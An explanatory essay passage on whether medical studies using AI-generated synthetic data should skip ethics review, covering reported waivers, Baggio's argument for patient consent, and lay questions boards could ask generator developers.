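Nature's editorial *Synthetic data can benefit medical research — but risks must be recognized* (2025) reports that some universities and research institutions are waiving ethics review, one of the existing checks, for studies that use synthetic data instead of human data. They are in Canada, the United States and Italy, according to Slashdot's *AI-generated Medical Data Can Sidestep Usual Ethics Review, Universities Say*, which relays Nature's news report. The argument for a waiver is that synthetic data reproduce the statistical properties of real records without including anybody's record.

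Baggio (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, argues that synthetic data do not remove the need for consent. The people whose records train the generator should agree to that use, including the possibility that it will produce synthetic patients from groups unlike their own. Patients should also know if a model trained on synthetic data is influencing their care. Researchers can ask for consent when they collect the records, but informing patients during care is harder. Baggio doubts that doctors could explain how a generator works, let alone which real patients shaped its output.

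Ending the waivers would not necessarily prevent inflated scores, because the waivers do not themselves cause them. An ethics board normally considers participants' rights, safety, dignity and well-being, not whether a generator fails to reproduce small lung nodules. But Jin and colleagues have written questions that people without technical training can ask developers, including who might be harmed because synthetic images cannot fully represent real illness. If a board asked this before approving a study, the developers would have a reason to find out which patients their generator leaves out.
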